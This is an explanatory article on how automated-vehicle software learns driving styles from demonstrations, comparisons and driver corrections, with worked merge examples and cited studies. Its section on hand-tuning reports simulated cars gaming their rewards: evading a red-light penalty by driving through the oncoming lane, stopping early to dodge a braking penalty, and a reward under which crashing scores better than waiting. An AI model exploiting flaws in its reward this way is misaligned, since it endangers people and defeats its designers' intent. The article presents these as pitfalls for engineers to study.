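# Learning driving styles and preferences for automated vehicles

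## Driving style as a set of trade-offs

In an automated car, software steers, accelerates and brakes, with or without a human supervising. The car can reach its destination without a crash in many ways. For example, it can pull into a gap in traffic or wait for the next one, and it can follow the car ahead closely or hang back. Human drivers differ in these choices, but each chooses fairly consistently, and that pattern is the person's driving style. In *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning*, Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2020) define a style as an individual trade-off between objectives that may conflict, such as travel time, comfort and caution. Courtesy toward other drivers is another such objective.

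An automated car has a driving style whether or not anyone designed one, because its software has to make the same trade-offs many times a minute. For a long time, engineers set these trade-offs by hand as numbers in a formula, but researchers have increasingly tried to learn the numbers from people.

### The planning loop

Much automated driving software works in a short cycle. Sensors and a map supply an estimate of the road and the other vehicles on it. The planner, which decides where the car goes next, then generates many candidate trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed at each point along it. It scores the candidates with a formula, rules out any that break a fixed constraint, and selects the highest-rated one that remains. The car drives only the first moments of that trajectory before the planner starts again from the new position, because the surrounding traffic has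 moved.

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner run on a prototype vehicle at Volkswagen. From the car's current state, the planner samples many combinations of acceleration and wheel angle, predicts where each would take the car, and repeats the sampling from each predicted state until it reaches the end of its planning horizon. It drops low-scoring branches along the way because the number of branches would otherwise grow exponentially. This leaves a large set of possible plans, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. The car changes lanes when the highest-scoring plan includes a lane change, with no separate rule for when to do so. The scoring formula therefore determines much of the car's style.

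Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of formula during training. A neural network learns to drive by trial and error, usually in simulation, and the formula determines its reward at each step. The trained network then drives without scoring alternatives on the road.

### Features, weights and three ways to merge

A scoring formula needs measurable inputs. Engineers call these features, and each is a quantity of a trajectory that a driver may care about. Speed is one, usually measured relative to the speed limit. Acceleration is another, both along the road (speeding up and braking) and across it (cornering). Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting. Headway is the distance or time between a car and the one ahead of it. Distance to the lane's edges or center shows how well the car holds its position. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*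 (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) uses 21 such raw features to score trajectories for Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu.

The usual way to combine features is a weighted sum, the reward function:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values for one trajectory and w is the list of weights. A negative weight marks a feature to avoid. Many engineers instead minimize a cost, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed.

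Suppose a car's planner has found three ways to merge onto a busy road. In merge A, the car accelerates hard into the first gap. In merge B, it adjusts its speed slightly and takes a later gap. In merge C, it waits until the road is clear. Each merge has two features, discomfort on an arbitrary scale and delay in seconds.

| Merge | Discomfort | Delay | R with weights (−0.5, −0.5) | R with weights (−0.1, −0.5) | R with weights (−1, −0.1) |
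|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −2.0 | **−0.4** | −4.0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | **−1.5** | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−0.5** |

In this description, a driving style is a choice of weights. For the same car, road and three options, the best choice is B if the weights are equal, A if they mostly penalize delay, and C if they mostly penalize discomfort.

Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice, because doubling both doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. With weights of −0.1 on discomfort and −0.5 on delay, one second of delay counts as much as five units of discomfort. With weights of −1 and −0.1, one unit of discomfort counts as much as ten seconds of delay. The planner selects A when the ratio of the discomfort weight to the delay weight is below two-thirds, C when it is above three, and B when it is in between. An observer who sees a driver take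 merge B therefore learns only that the driver's ratio lies between two-thirds and three.

A weighted sum also can't represent every preference. A fourth merge with discomfort 3 and delay 1 would be gentler than A and quicker than B, and some people might well like it best. But no pair of weights would select it, because it beats A only if discomfort has more weight than delay, and it beats B only if discomfort has less than half the weight of delay.

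### Measuring comfort, aggressiveness and caution

Everyday words for driving styles correspond fairly well to physical measurements. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses five comfort limits from earlier research: the hardest acceptable acceleration and braking, the largest sideways acceleration, and the largest jerk along and across the road. Its "normal" profile takes these limits from what seated occupants tolerate, and its "aggressive" profile from the extremes of observed human driving. It also cites studies of everyday driving that treat sustained high jerk as the mark of an aggressive driver. In nine motorway drives reported in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* (2026), lane changes in the aggressive style generally took less time and involved more sideways acceleration than those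 in the conservative style.

Cautious driving is mostly a matter of keeping distance. Menner and colleagues describe it with two numbers per driver, a minimum gap and a safety time. The gap a driver wants is the minimum plus the distance the car covers during the safety time, so it grows with speed. A driver with a minimum of 5 meters and a safety time of 1.5 seconds would want 35 meters at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). A related measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. It distinguishes a dangerous gap from one that is only small. Two cars 10 meters apart will not collide if they stay at the same speed, but they will collide in one second if the gap keeps closing at 10 meters per second.

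Changing the reward weights changes how simulated cars drive. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained a "fast" and a "comfort" driver on a simulated city street with one lane in each direction. Both rewards penalized a short time to collision equally, but the comfort reward halved the weights on speed and on keeping a typical human headway, and subtracted the square of the jerk. Neither driver crashed in 25 test runs at several traffic levels. The two differed mainly in how far they stayed behind the car ahead, with an average headway of 3.0 seconds for the fast driver and 6.4 for the comfort one. On a street with traffic lights and cars ahead, the fast driver gained little speed, averaging 4.51 meters per second against 4.40, a difference of under 3 percent.

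A single network can also learn many driving styles. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained one on 1.6 billion simulated kilometers in a system called Gigaflow, where the same network controlled every road user. Each simulated driver got its own random reward weights, which the network received as an input. After training, changing this input could make the network drive cautiously or aggressively, with no retraining. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Pairs in which both cars had a very low collision penalty made up 1 percent of all pairs but accounted for 8 percent of collisions. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the penalty beyond a quarter of its maximum made no further difference.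 Changing the weights can likewise have no effect in the merge example, where B stays the best choice over a wide range of weights.

Making a ride more comfortable can make it less safe as well as slower. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained simulated drivers with no comfort limits, then with the aggressive limits, then with the normal ones. With their best method for enforcing the limits, the share of cars that reached their goal fell from 98.7 to 96.9 to 92.7 percent, and the share that collided rose from 0.5 to 1.7 to 2.3 percent. A car that may not brake or swerve sharply has fewer ways to avoid a collision. The drivers without limits did well partly because they made last-second maneuvers that no passenger would accept. The comparison between aggressive and normal limits is more realistic, because people drive in both of those ways.

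That experiment imposed comfort as a hard limit, which rules out an uncomfortable maneuver however large the gain. If comfort were a weight instead, the car would make the maneuver whenever the gain was large enough to outweigh the discomfort. Most designs use both limits and weights. Menner and colleagues keep collision avoidance and other safety constraints fixed and use the driver's data only to adjust the choice among plans that satisfy them, so the car does not learn to speed from a passenger who speeds when driving.

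### Why hand-tuning gave way to learning

Setting the weights by trial and error takes a lot of testing. Fan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that judging a single set of weights took thousands of driving scenarios or more, in simulation and on the road. Weights that suited simple scenes often failed in complicated ones, which meant further tuning and sometimes new features. Features can also overlap, as acceleration and jerk do, which makes it hard to tell which weight to change.

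There is also no agreed target to tune toward. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no intuitive guidelines for balancing safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and noted that the best weights can change with the situation or the maneuver. The standard tests of driving software also weigh these goals differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues observe that one test penalizes running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while a second ignores red lights, penalizes hard braking and strongly rewards progress.

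Reward weights that look sensible can produce absurd behavior. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle that will not move. If the reward subtracts 0.5 for every second of delay and 50 for a crash, the penalty for waiting 100 seconds equals the penalty for crashing, and a car that expects a longer wait scores better by driving into the obstacle.

Some faults come from the features themselves, and no choice of weights can fix them. Sisask and colleagues penalized cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line on their map covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to go around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Braoui and colleagues first penalized their car for failing to brake within set distances of a red light. The car either stopped too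 early or, with shorter distances, avoided the penalty entirely, so they replaced the rule with an imaginary stationary car at the stop line.

The weights can be learned from data instead of tuned by hand, and early comparisons favored learning. Rosbach and colleagues found that weights learned from human driving matched that driving better than weights their experts had tuned. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports a similar gain. In *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022), learned weights also lowered the failure rate in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what happens next. This is stronger evidence than resemblance to human driving, which is a lenient test for weights fitted to that driving. The paper also notes that its learned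 weights may not be the ones human drivers use, and may not suit a different planner.

Software can learn a driving style from demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations are recordings of a person driving. Inverse reinforcement learning uses them to infer the reward that best explains the behavior, while imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the driving directly, without inferring a reward first. In a comparison, a person chooses the better of two trajectories, and the software fits a reward to these choices.

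### Whose preferences count

Each of these methods uses data from particular people, and three groups have a stake in the result: the person whose driving is recorded, the passenger (who may be the same person), and everyone else on the road, including pedestrians and other drivers.

Research on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, has mostly based the system's settings on how the driver drives manually. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this assumes people want to be driven the way they drive, and that earlier studies disagree on whether they do. Some found a preference for a familiar style, while others found that all drivers preferred a more defensive one.

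Other road users have to predict what an automated car will do, even though they neither ride in it nor supply its training data. In 2019, *Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving* noted that several human drivers had run into automated cars and that experts partly blamed the cars' unfamiliar behavior, but the cases were too few to establish a cause. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that cars trained entirely in simulation can learn conventions that work among themselves and are incompatible with people. For example, the cars that Sisask and colleagues trained had no collisions in 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of them. The reward also had no term for yielding to pedestrians, and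 the cars stopped for only 39 percent of those waiting at a crosswalk.

The three groups' wishes can conflict over a single merge. A passenger who is late may want merge A, which can force the driver behind to brake. A passenger who gets carsick may want C, which can hold up a line of cars on the ramp. The two features, discomfort and delay, cover only the people inside the car, so they leave out the braking and the line whatever their weights. Engineers can add a feature for the braking that a merge causes, but that feature needs a weight too. Recordings can show how much consideration the recorded driver gave others, but those others may want more.

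## Learning a reward function from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a recording of someone driving and searches for weights that would explain it, the reverse of a planner, which takes weights and works out how to drive. One choice narrows the possible weights only a little, as in merge B, but a few minutes of driving contain many choices, and IRL fits one set of weights to all of them.

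The procedure is a loop:

1. Record a person driving, along with the road and the surrounding traffic.
2. Compute the features of the recorded trajectories, such as jerk and headway.
3. Use the current weights, which can be random at first, to predict how the person would drive in the same situations, and compute the features of the predicted trajectories.
4. Compare the two sets of features and adjust the weights. If the predicted driving is jerkier than the recorded driving, for example, increase the penalty on jerk.
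5. Go back to step 3 with the new weights, and stop when the differences are small.

An early version of this loop, described by Abbeel and Ng (2004) in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned driving styles on a simulated highway. The car's speed was fixed at 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it had to steer around other cars or leave the road to avoid hitting them. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favored the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. In each round, the algorithm chose the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscored all earlier simulated drivers by the widest margin, then trained a new driver to maximize that reward. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked the best result by eye.

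The learned drivers reproduced all five styles. In the nice style, both the human and the learned driver spent about 60 percent of the time in the right lane. The learned weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that a learned driver can perform well even if its weights are wrong. If two drivers have the same average features, any weighted sum of those features gives them the same average reward. A learned driver that matches the human's average features therefore does as well as the human by the human's own standard, provided that standard is a weighted sum of the listed features. The proof applies only to situations in which the features match, so the wrong weights may still produce the wrong behavior on a different road.

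### The maximum-entropy model

Step 3 needs a rule that turns weights into predictions. If the rule is that people always take the highest-scoring trajectory, a single careless maneuver can leave no sensible weights that fit the whole recording. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used probabilities instead. In their model, a driver chooses trajectory τ with probability

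P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z

where w·φ(τ) is the trajectory's reward and Z is the sum of exp(w·φ) over every trajectory the driver could have taken. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The exponential comes from maximizing entropy. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the recording. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which is the most evenly spread and so adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the features. Maximizing entropy while matching the features, with the probabilities summing to one, gives log P(τ) = w·φ(τ) + constant, which is the formula above. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the feature-matching constraints, one for each feature.

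To fit the weights, the algorithm maximizes the log-probability of the recorded trajectory, w·φ(recorded) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to the weights is the average of the features under the model's own probabilities. The gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights, is therefore

gradient = φ(recorded) − Σ P(τ) φ(τ)

or demonstrated features minus expected features. Suppose the driver takes merge B and the starting weights are −0.5 on discomfort and −0.5 on delay.

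| Merge | Discomfort | Delay | R | exp(R) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.31 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.51 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 0.082 | 0.19 |

The expected discomfort is 1.74 and the expected delay is 1.94. Merge B has a discomfort of 1 and a delay of 2, so the gradient is (−0.74, 0.06). The driver's merge was smoother than the model predicted, so the update makes discomfort count for more and barely changes the weight on delay.

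A step of half the gradient moves the weights to about −0.87 and −0.47. The probability of A falls to 0.11, while B rises to 0.57 and C to 0.33. The model's average delay is now 2.76, which is too high, so the next step increases the penalty on delay.

If B is the only demonstration, these steps make the weights grow without limit, because larger weights always fit a little better. Weights of (−1, −1) give B a probability of 0.67, and weights of (−5, −5) give it 0.99. Doubling every weight doesn't change which option a planner picks, but in this model the size of the weights represents how reliably the driver picks the best option. Engineers usually stop the growth by penalizing large weights.

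Varied choices also stop it, and they are more informative. Suppose the driver faces the same merge ten times and takes A once, B seven times and C twice. The best-fitting weights are then about −1.19 on discomfort and −0.81 on delay, a ratio of 1.5. If the driver had taken B every time, the ratio could be anywhere between two-thirds and three. The occasional choices of A and C narrow that range because they show how close each option is to B in the driver's preferences.

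Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on route choice, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model predicted the most likely route from a trip's start and end. On average, this route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for the fastest route. This was evidence that people's choices reveal trade-offs beyond travel time, but choosing streets is a much smaller problem than steering and braking.

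### Too many trajectories to add up

Z is easy to compute for three merges, but impossible to compute for all the ways a car can move. A car that could choose among 15 combinations of steering and acceleration every tenth of a second would have more than 10⁵⁸ possible trajectories over five seconds. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route by working backward from the destination and adding up the possibilities at each of some 300,000 road segments. That method works only with a manageable list of places, and the position, speed and heading of a moving car and the cars around it vary continuously.

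In 2012, Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun published a method that avoids the problem by approximating the reward near the recorded trajectory with a quadratic function. The exponential of that function is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has an exact formula. The method assumes that the recorded trajectory is better than any small variation of it. It is fast, but it compares the recording only with very similar trajectories. If a driver took merge B, it would compare B with slightly earlier or gentler versions of B, but not with A or C.

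The alternative is to sum over only a limited set of candidates generated by a planner. The set can include quite different maneuvers, but the result then depends on which ones it contains. For example, adding the fourth merge from earlier, with discomfort 3 and delay 1, changes the first gradient from (−0.74, 0.06) to (−1.03, 0.28), even though the driver did the same thing.

### From highway drivers to a prototype planner

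*Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) applied IRL to individual people's driving on a real highway. It used a cruder shortcut for step 3, replacing the average features with those of the single best trajectory under the current weights. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method produced distinct average acceleration and jerk for two users. This shows that the method can tell two people apart, but the sample is too small to show how well it works for drivers in general. The shortcut discards information. In the merge example, B is already the best option under the starting weights, so the features would match and the weights would never change.

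In the Volkswagen experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the planner sampled about 4,000 possible plans in each cycle and scored each on 12 features. The plan closest to the human's drive served as the demonstration. When training started from random weights, it reduced the average distance between the planner's choice and the human's drive by 73 percent on straight roads and 43 percent on curvy ones. When it started from an expert's hand-tuned weights, the reductions were 22 percent and 4 percent.

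The algorithm therefore improved only modestly on the expert's weights, and only slightly on curves. The comparison also favored the algorithm, because it learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads, while the expert had tuned one set for general driving. The researchers had switched off the recognition of other road users, so the experiment covered speed, comfort and position on the road but not gaps or merging.

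Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) focused on driving in traffic in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) dataset, a public set of vehicle recordings. The part they used gives the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second, over 15 minutes of one morning on a 640-meter stretch of US Highway 101. They chose 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and learned a separate reward function for each driver.

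For each five-second situation, they generated about 30 candidate maneuvers by combining a choice of lane with a range of final speeds. They simulated each candidate and made the cars behind brake if it left them too little room. The features covered speed, acceleration, jerk, the risk of hitting the car ahead or being hit from behind, collisions, and how much the maneuver made others brake. To evaluate a reward function, they took the three candidates that were most likely under it and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual position.

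| Model | Average error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| One reward per driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward shared by all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

Both learned rewards did much better than the fixed rules, but the advantage of personal rewards over a shared one is less certain. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds. Huang and colleagues cut this recording into 50 five-second pieces, then trained on a random 35 and tested on the other 15. The pieces total 250 seconds, so they must overlap, and each personal reward was tested on much the same moments it had learned from. Some of the personal rewards' advantage may therefore reflect that minute of traffic rather than a lasting driving style. Their advantage also shrank, to 2.32 meters against 2.72 for the shared reward, when the planner had to predict the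 surrounding cars' movements instead of taking them from the recording.

### One reward, many drivers and changing situations

A reward function fitted to many drivers describes an average driver, who may not resemble any of them. If half the drivers are hurried and half are relaxed, the fitted weights describe someone in between. Fitting a separate reward function to each driver avoids this but requires enough data on each one.

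In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) learned a distribution of rewards across drivers. They used 270 trajectories from roundabouts in Germany and the United States, choosing drivers who had little interaction with others, and described each drive by its acceleration, jerk and deviation from a target speed. One version sorted the drives into three groups and learned a reward for each group. Another learned a reward from every drive and, for a new driver, averaged the rewards of the most similar drives.

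On 60 test drives, a single reward predicted positions with an average error of 9.91 meters. Using three rewards reduced the error to 8.67 meters, and averaging over 19 similar drives reduced it to 6.46. In artificial data without noise, using only the most similar drive worked best. In real data, one short drive is a noisy sample of a person's preferences, so averaging over similar drives helped. The method assumes that drives with similar features come from similar preferences. This is more plausible on a clear road than in a queue, where hurried and relaxed drivers move at the same speed.

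The same idea can identify a new customer's driving style from little driving. Sheng and colleagues learned rewards for 42 drivers following other cars around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and sorted them into four groups. They then matched new drivers to a group using ten or fewer episodes of following a car. They tested only seven new drivers and at best matched six correctly, an accuracy of 85.7 percent. With fewer than six episodes, accuracy was below 60 percent.

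One person's weights may also change with the situation. Staying in the center of the lane matters more to most drivers on a straight road than in a sharp bend, where they tend to cut the corner a little. *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to set new weights in each planning cycle, using the features and actions of the plans from the previous cycle. The method was tested on streets in central Hamburg. In sharp turns, and where the car had to stop, start and turn at lights, the resulting plans were on average 21 percent closer to the human's driving than those of a method that chose among a few learned sets of weights. In simple lane following, the network did worse than fixed weights because its weights kept varying when they didn't need to.

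Weights that change every cycle are also harder to inspect. An engineer can read a fixed list of 15 numbers and see that it penalizes jerk too little, but when a network produces a new list every cycle, the engineer has to judge it mostly by how the car drives.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use IRL, often to model other road users. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) recommends it for building simulated human drivers, because learned rewards can produce varied behavior that engineers can still interpret. The survey also covers adversarial IRL, which trains a second network to distinguish human driving from generated driving and extracts a reward from it. This reward is intended to still work when the environment responds differently. *SocialTraj* (2025) predicts where nearby cars will go by using the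 maximum-entropy model to estimate how much weight each driver gives to other people's rewards.

An alternative to IRL is behavior cloning, which copies a driver's actions directly. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) treats the two as the main branches of imitation learning. Cloning avoids the sum over trajectories, but IRL produces weights that an engineer can read, adjust and give to a planner with its own safety constraints.

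### How learned weights can mislead

If a feature is missing from the list, the algorithm attributes its effect to the listed features. Suppose a driver passes up merge A because it would force a truck to brake. With only discomfort and delay as features, IRL attributes the choice to a dislike of discomfort, and the car will then merge gently even when the road behind is empty. When Huang and colleagues removed the feature for braking imposed on others, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.20 meters for personal rewards and from 2.68 to 3.41 meters for the shared one.

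A feature can also have the wrong form. A single weight on the distance to the side of the road can make more distance better or worse, but it can't represent a preference for the middle of a lane. In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) met this problem in a simulator and divided each sensor's range into 16 intervals with separate weights, which increased the number of features from 13 to 208. The learned weight for a side sensor was highest right beside the highway wall, where the car was in its lane, and dropped slightly farther from the wall, where the car would have straddled two lanes.

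Even with the right features, different weights can explain the same driving equally well. If every weight is zero, the reward function explains any behavior, because all trajectories are equally good. If two features always change together in the recordings, no amount of such data can show which one the driver cares about. The maximum-entropy model selects a single distribution over trajectories, but several sets of weights may produce that distribution. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason.

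This ambiguity matters most when a car applies its learned weights in a new place. In *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Dolan and Lee had four people steer around cones on a closed course. Several sets of weights often produced the same path, so the researchers chose the set with the most even weights, a reasonable tie-break that gives no information about the driver's preferences. One driver's weight for staying near the center of the lane was 0.10 with one obstacle and 0.48 with two. When the researchers applied the weights from the one-obstacle course to a new layout, the average path error grew from 0.12 to 0.49 meters and the speed error from 0.23 to 3.4 meters per second. They attributed the errors to the natural variability of human driving and called for more data, but the shift in that driver's weight suggests that ambiguity, or a real change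 in preference between courses, may also have contributed.

The maximum-entropy model handles drivers' random mistakes fairly well because it gives every trajectory some probability, with lower probabilities for errors that reduce the reward more. But it can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a preference. If a driver always follows too closely because they misjudge distances, the learned reward will favor short gaps, and the car will reproduce the habit. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes imperfect demonstrators as a central concern for IRL and cites work that learns from demonstrations of varying quality. That approach needs some way to tell good driving from bad, which the recordings alone may not provide.

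The usual scores do not show whether a passenger would like the result. Rosbach and colleagues measured distance from a human's drive, and Huang and colleagues measured the error in a car's final position. Huang's score counts a two-meter error along a highway, which is hardly noticeable, the same as a two-meter error sideways, which is more than half the width of a lane. Sun and colleagues asked ten students which simulated drive better mimicked the real one, but not which they would rather ride in. People may not want a car that drives the way they do, so Gu and colleagues asked their drivers to drive as they would find comfortable if the car were driving itself. But they too scored the result by how closely it matched the demonstration.

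## Learning from comparisons, ratings and takeovers

Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning both need someone to demonstrate the driving, but some passengers can't drive, and others want the car to drive differently from how they would. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives an aggressive maneuver as an example of driving that is hard to demonstrate. It adds that people also struggle to score a maneuver with a number. Choosing the better of two drives is easier, and preference learning fits a reward function to those choices.

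Comparisons can also cover situations that recordings seldom contain, such as the dilemmas Sadigh (2017) mentions in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, in which both options are bad. Such dilemmas are very unlikely to appear in ordinary driving data, but a simulator can create one and show both options.

### A model of choosing between two drives

Preference learning predicts choices with the maximum-entropy model, which for only two trajectories simplifies to:

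P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A))))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if B's reward is one unit higher, and to 95 percent if it is three units higher.

In the merge example, weights of −0.5 on both discomfort and delay give merge B a reward 0.5 higher than merge A. A passenger with these weights would choose B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62 percent, and A with probability of about 38 percent.

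Suppose the software initially treats three sets of weights as equally likely, and the passenger then chooses B over A. Using Bayes' rule, the software multiplies each set's probability by the probability of that choice under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to one.

| Weights (discomfort, delay) | Probability before | Predicted chance of choosing B | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
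| (−0.5, −0.5) | 33% | 62% | 33% |
| (−0.1, −0.5) | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| (−1, −0.1) | 33% | 94% | 50% |

The average weights move from about (−0.53, −0.37) to (−0.68, −0.30), so discomfort now counts for more and delay for less. All three sets remain possible, so later answers can correct a careless one.

### Choosing the next question

An answer to an A-or-B question carries at most one bit of information, so a system that asks poor questions needs many of them. In active querying, the software selects or generates the pair of drives whose comparison should rule out the most candidate reward functions. Each answer lowers the probability of the candidates under which it was unlikely. Sadigh calls the total reduction, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the volume removed. Her algorithm looks for the pair that removes the most volume even if the passenger gives the less informative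 answer.

After the answer above, a question about B and C would remove at least 45 percent of the volume. A question about A and C would remove at least 37 percent, and repeating the first question would remove at least 27 percent. The software would therefore ask about B and C. B ranks higher than C under the first two sets of weights but not under the third, so the answer helps to separate the first two from the third.

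Sadigh's algorithm generates each pair from scratch by choosing the starting positions, the movements of another car, and two ways of driving through the resulting situation. She proved that, ignoring errors from the numerical approximations, choosing one question at a time removes at least 95 percent as much volume as the best possible strategy if it is allowed roughly three times as many questions.

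In simulation, Sadigh tested the algorithm on a reward with five features: distance from the road's edges, staying in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A simulated user with known weights answered the questions. The algorithm's estimates came closer to those weights than estimates from randomly chosen situations or a prepared list of questions. They were close to the true values after 200 questions, which is more than most customers would answer.

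Sadigh's human participants each answered ten questions. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, drives based on their learned weights and drives based on slightly or greatly altered weights. They tended to prefer the learned weights, but most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can personalize a car. Sadigh attributed this to the features and the simulator. The study design may also have contributed, because learning began from the same reference weights for everyone and ten answers may not move them far.

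The volume rule can also favor useless questions. If two drives are identical, every candidate predicts a 50 percent chance of either answer. By the formula above, asking about them would remove half the volume, the most the rule can guarantee, yet the answer would reveal nothing. Software can exclude identical pairs, but nearly identical ones cause much the same problem and are hard for people to judge. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) therefore balances how much a correct answer would reveal against how confidently a person could give it.

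### Sliders, complaints and questionnaires

A passenger who strongly prefers merge B and one who barely prefers it give the same answer to an A-or-B question. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) replaces the choice with a slider, so people can also show how strongly they prefer one option. In a driving simulation, the slider worked better than a strict choice.

Complaints take less effort, because the passenger responds only when something is wrong. In *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024), 20 people watched videos of simulated automated driving, so they couldn't feel braking or jerk. The software started with equal weights on three goals and adjusted them after each person's first, second and third complaints. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the adjusted weights and the preferences people reported in a questionnaire. This measure is lenient when all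 the weights are positive. If someone weights the goals at 60, 30 and 10 percent, their similarity to the equal starting weights is 0.85 before they make any complaint.

Questionnaires can also help a car interpret a request such as "drive more cautiously." *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) recorded 30 people driving in a motion simulator and asked them how aggressively they usually drive. A neural network learned to represent each person's style with three numbers, and the researchers used the questionnaire answers to work out how to change those numbers to make the driving more or less aggressive.

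The researchers then recorded 24 new people driving and let each of them ride with a copy of their own style and with versions shifted 15 points up and down an aggressiveness scale that runs from 11 to 55. Participants rated the version shifted up as noticeably more aggressive than the copy and the version shifted down as noticeably less aggressive. The aggressive version drove faster, changed lanes more often and left smaller gaps when merging back. A passenger could therefore start from a familiar style and adjust it, but Schrum and colleagues did not establish how far to shift it for a given person. They tested only light traffic on a two-lane highway.

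### Learning from pedals and speed settings

When drivers press a pedal or change the set speed while using an assistance system, they give feedback without being asked. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by engineers at Porsche and three universities, tests a system that learns from these corrections.

The system controls only the speed, and the driver steers. It uses a map to slow down for curves and to reach each lower speed limit exactly at the sign, and it speeds up for a higher limit only after passing the sign. Earlier research by some of the same engineers had found that most interventions were voluntary speed adjustments, often in curves or where the limit changed. Drivers who made more of them were less satisfied. Each driver intervened consistently only at certain places, such as a few curves on a commute, so the new system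 learns a separate speed for each stretch of a familiar route.

Copying the corrections exactly would work badly, because drivers tend to react late and then overcorrect. The algorithm first extends each correction backward by half its length, up to three seconds. If a driver presses the accelerator between 100 and 160 meters along the road, the extended correction begins at 70 meters. The algorithm then averages the driver's speed with the system's own and smooths the result. If the system drove at 70 km/h and the driver accelerated to 80, the next drive would use 75. If the driver accelerated to 80 again, the drive after that would use 77.5. The system adopts changes to the set speed without averaging.

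The study had 43 participants, 14 women and 29 men, who all regularly used driver assistance. They sat in a car cockpit on a moving platform surrounded by screens and drove a winding 4.5-kilometer rural road that passed through a small village. After two practice drives, they drove three times with the ordinary system. They corrected it as they liked on the first two drives and left it alone on the third. They then did the same with the learning system, which had learned from their second drive with the ordinary system and updated itself after each new drive.

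| Measure | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speeds (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
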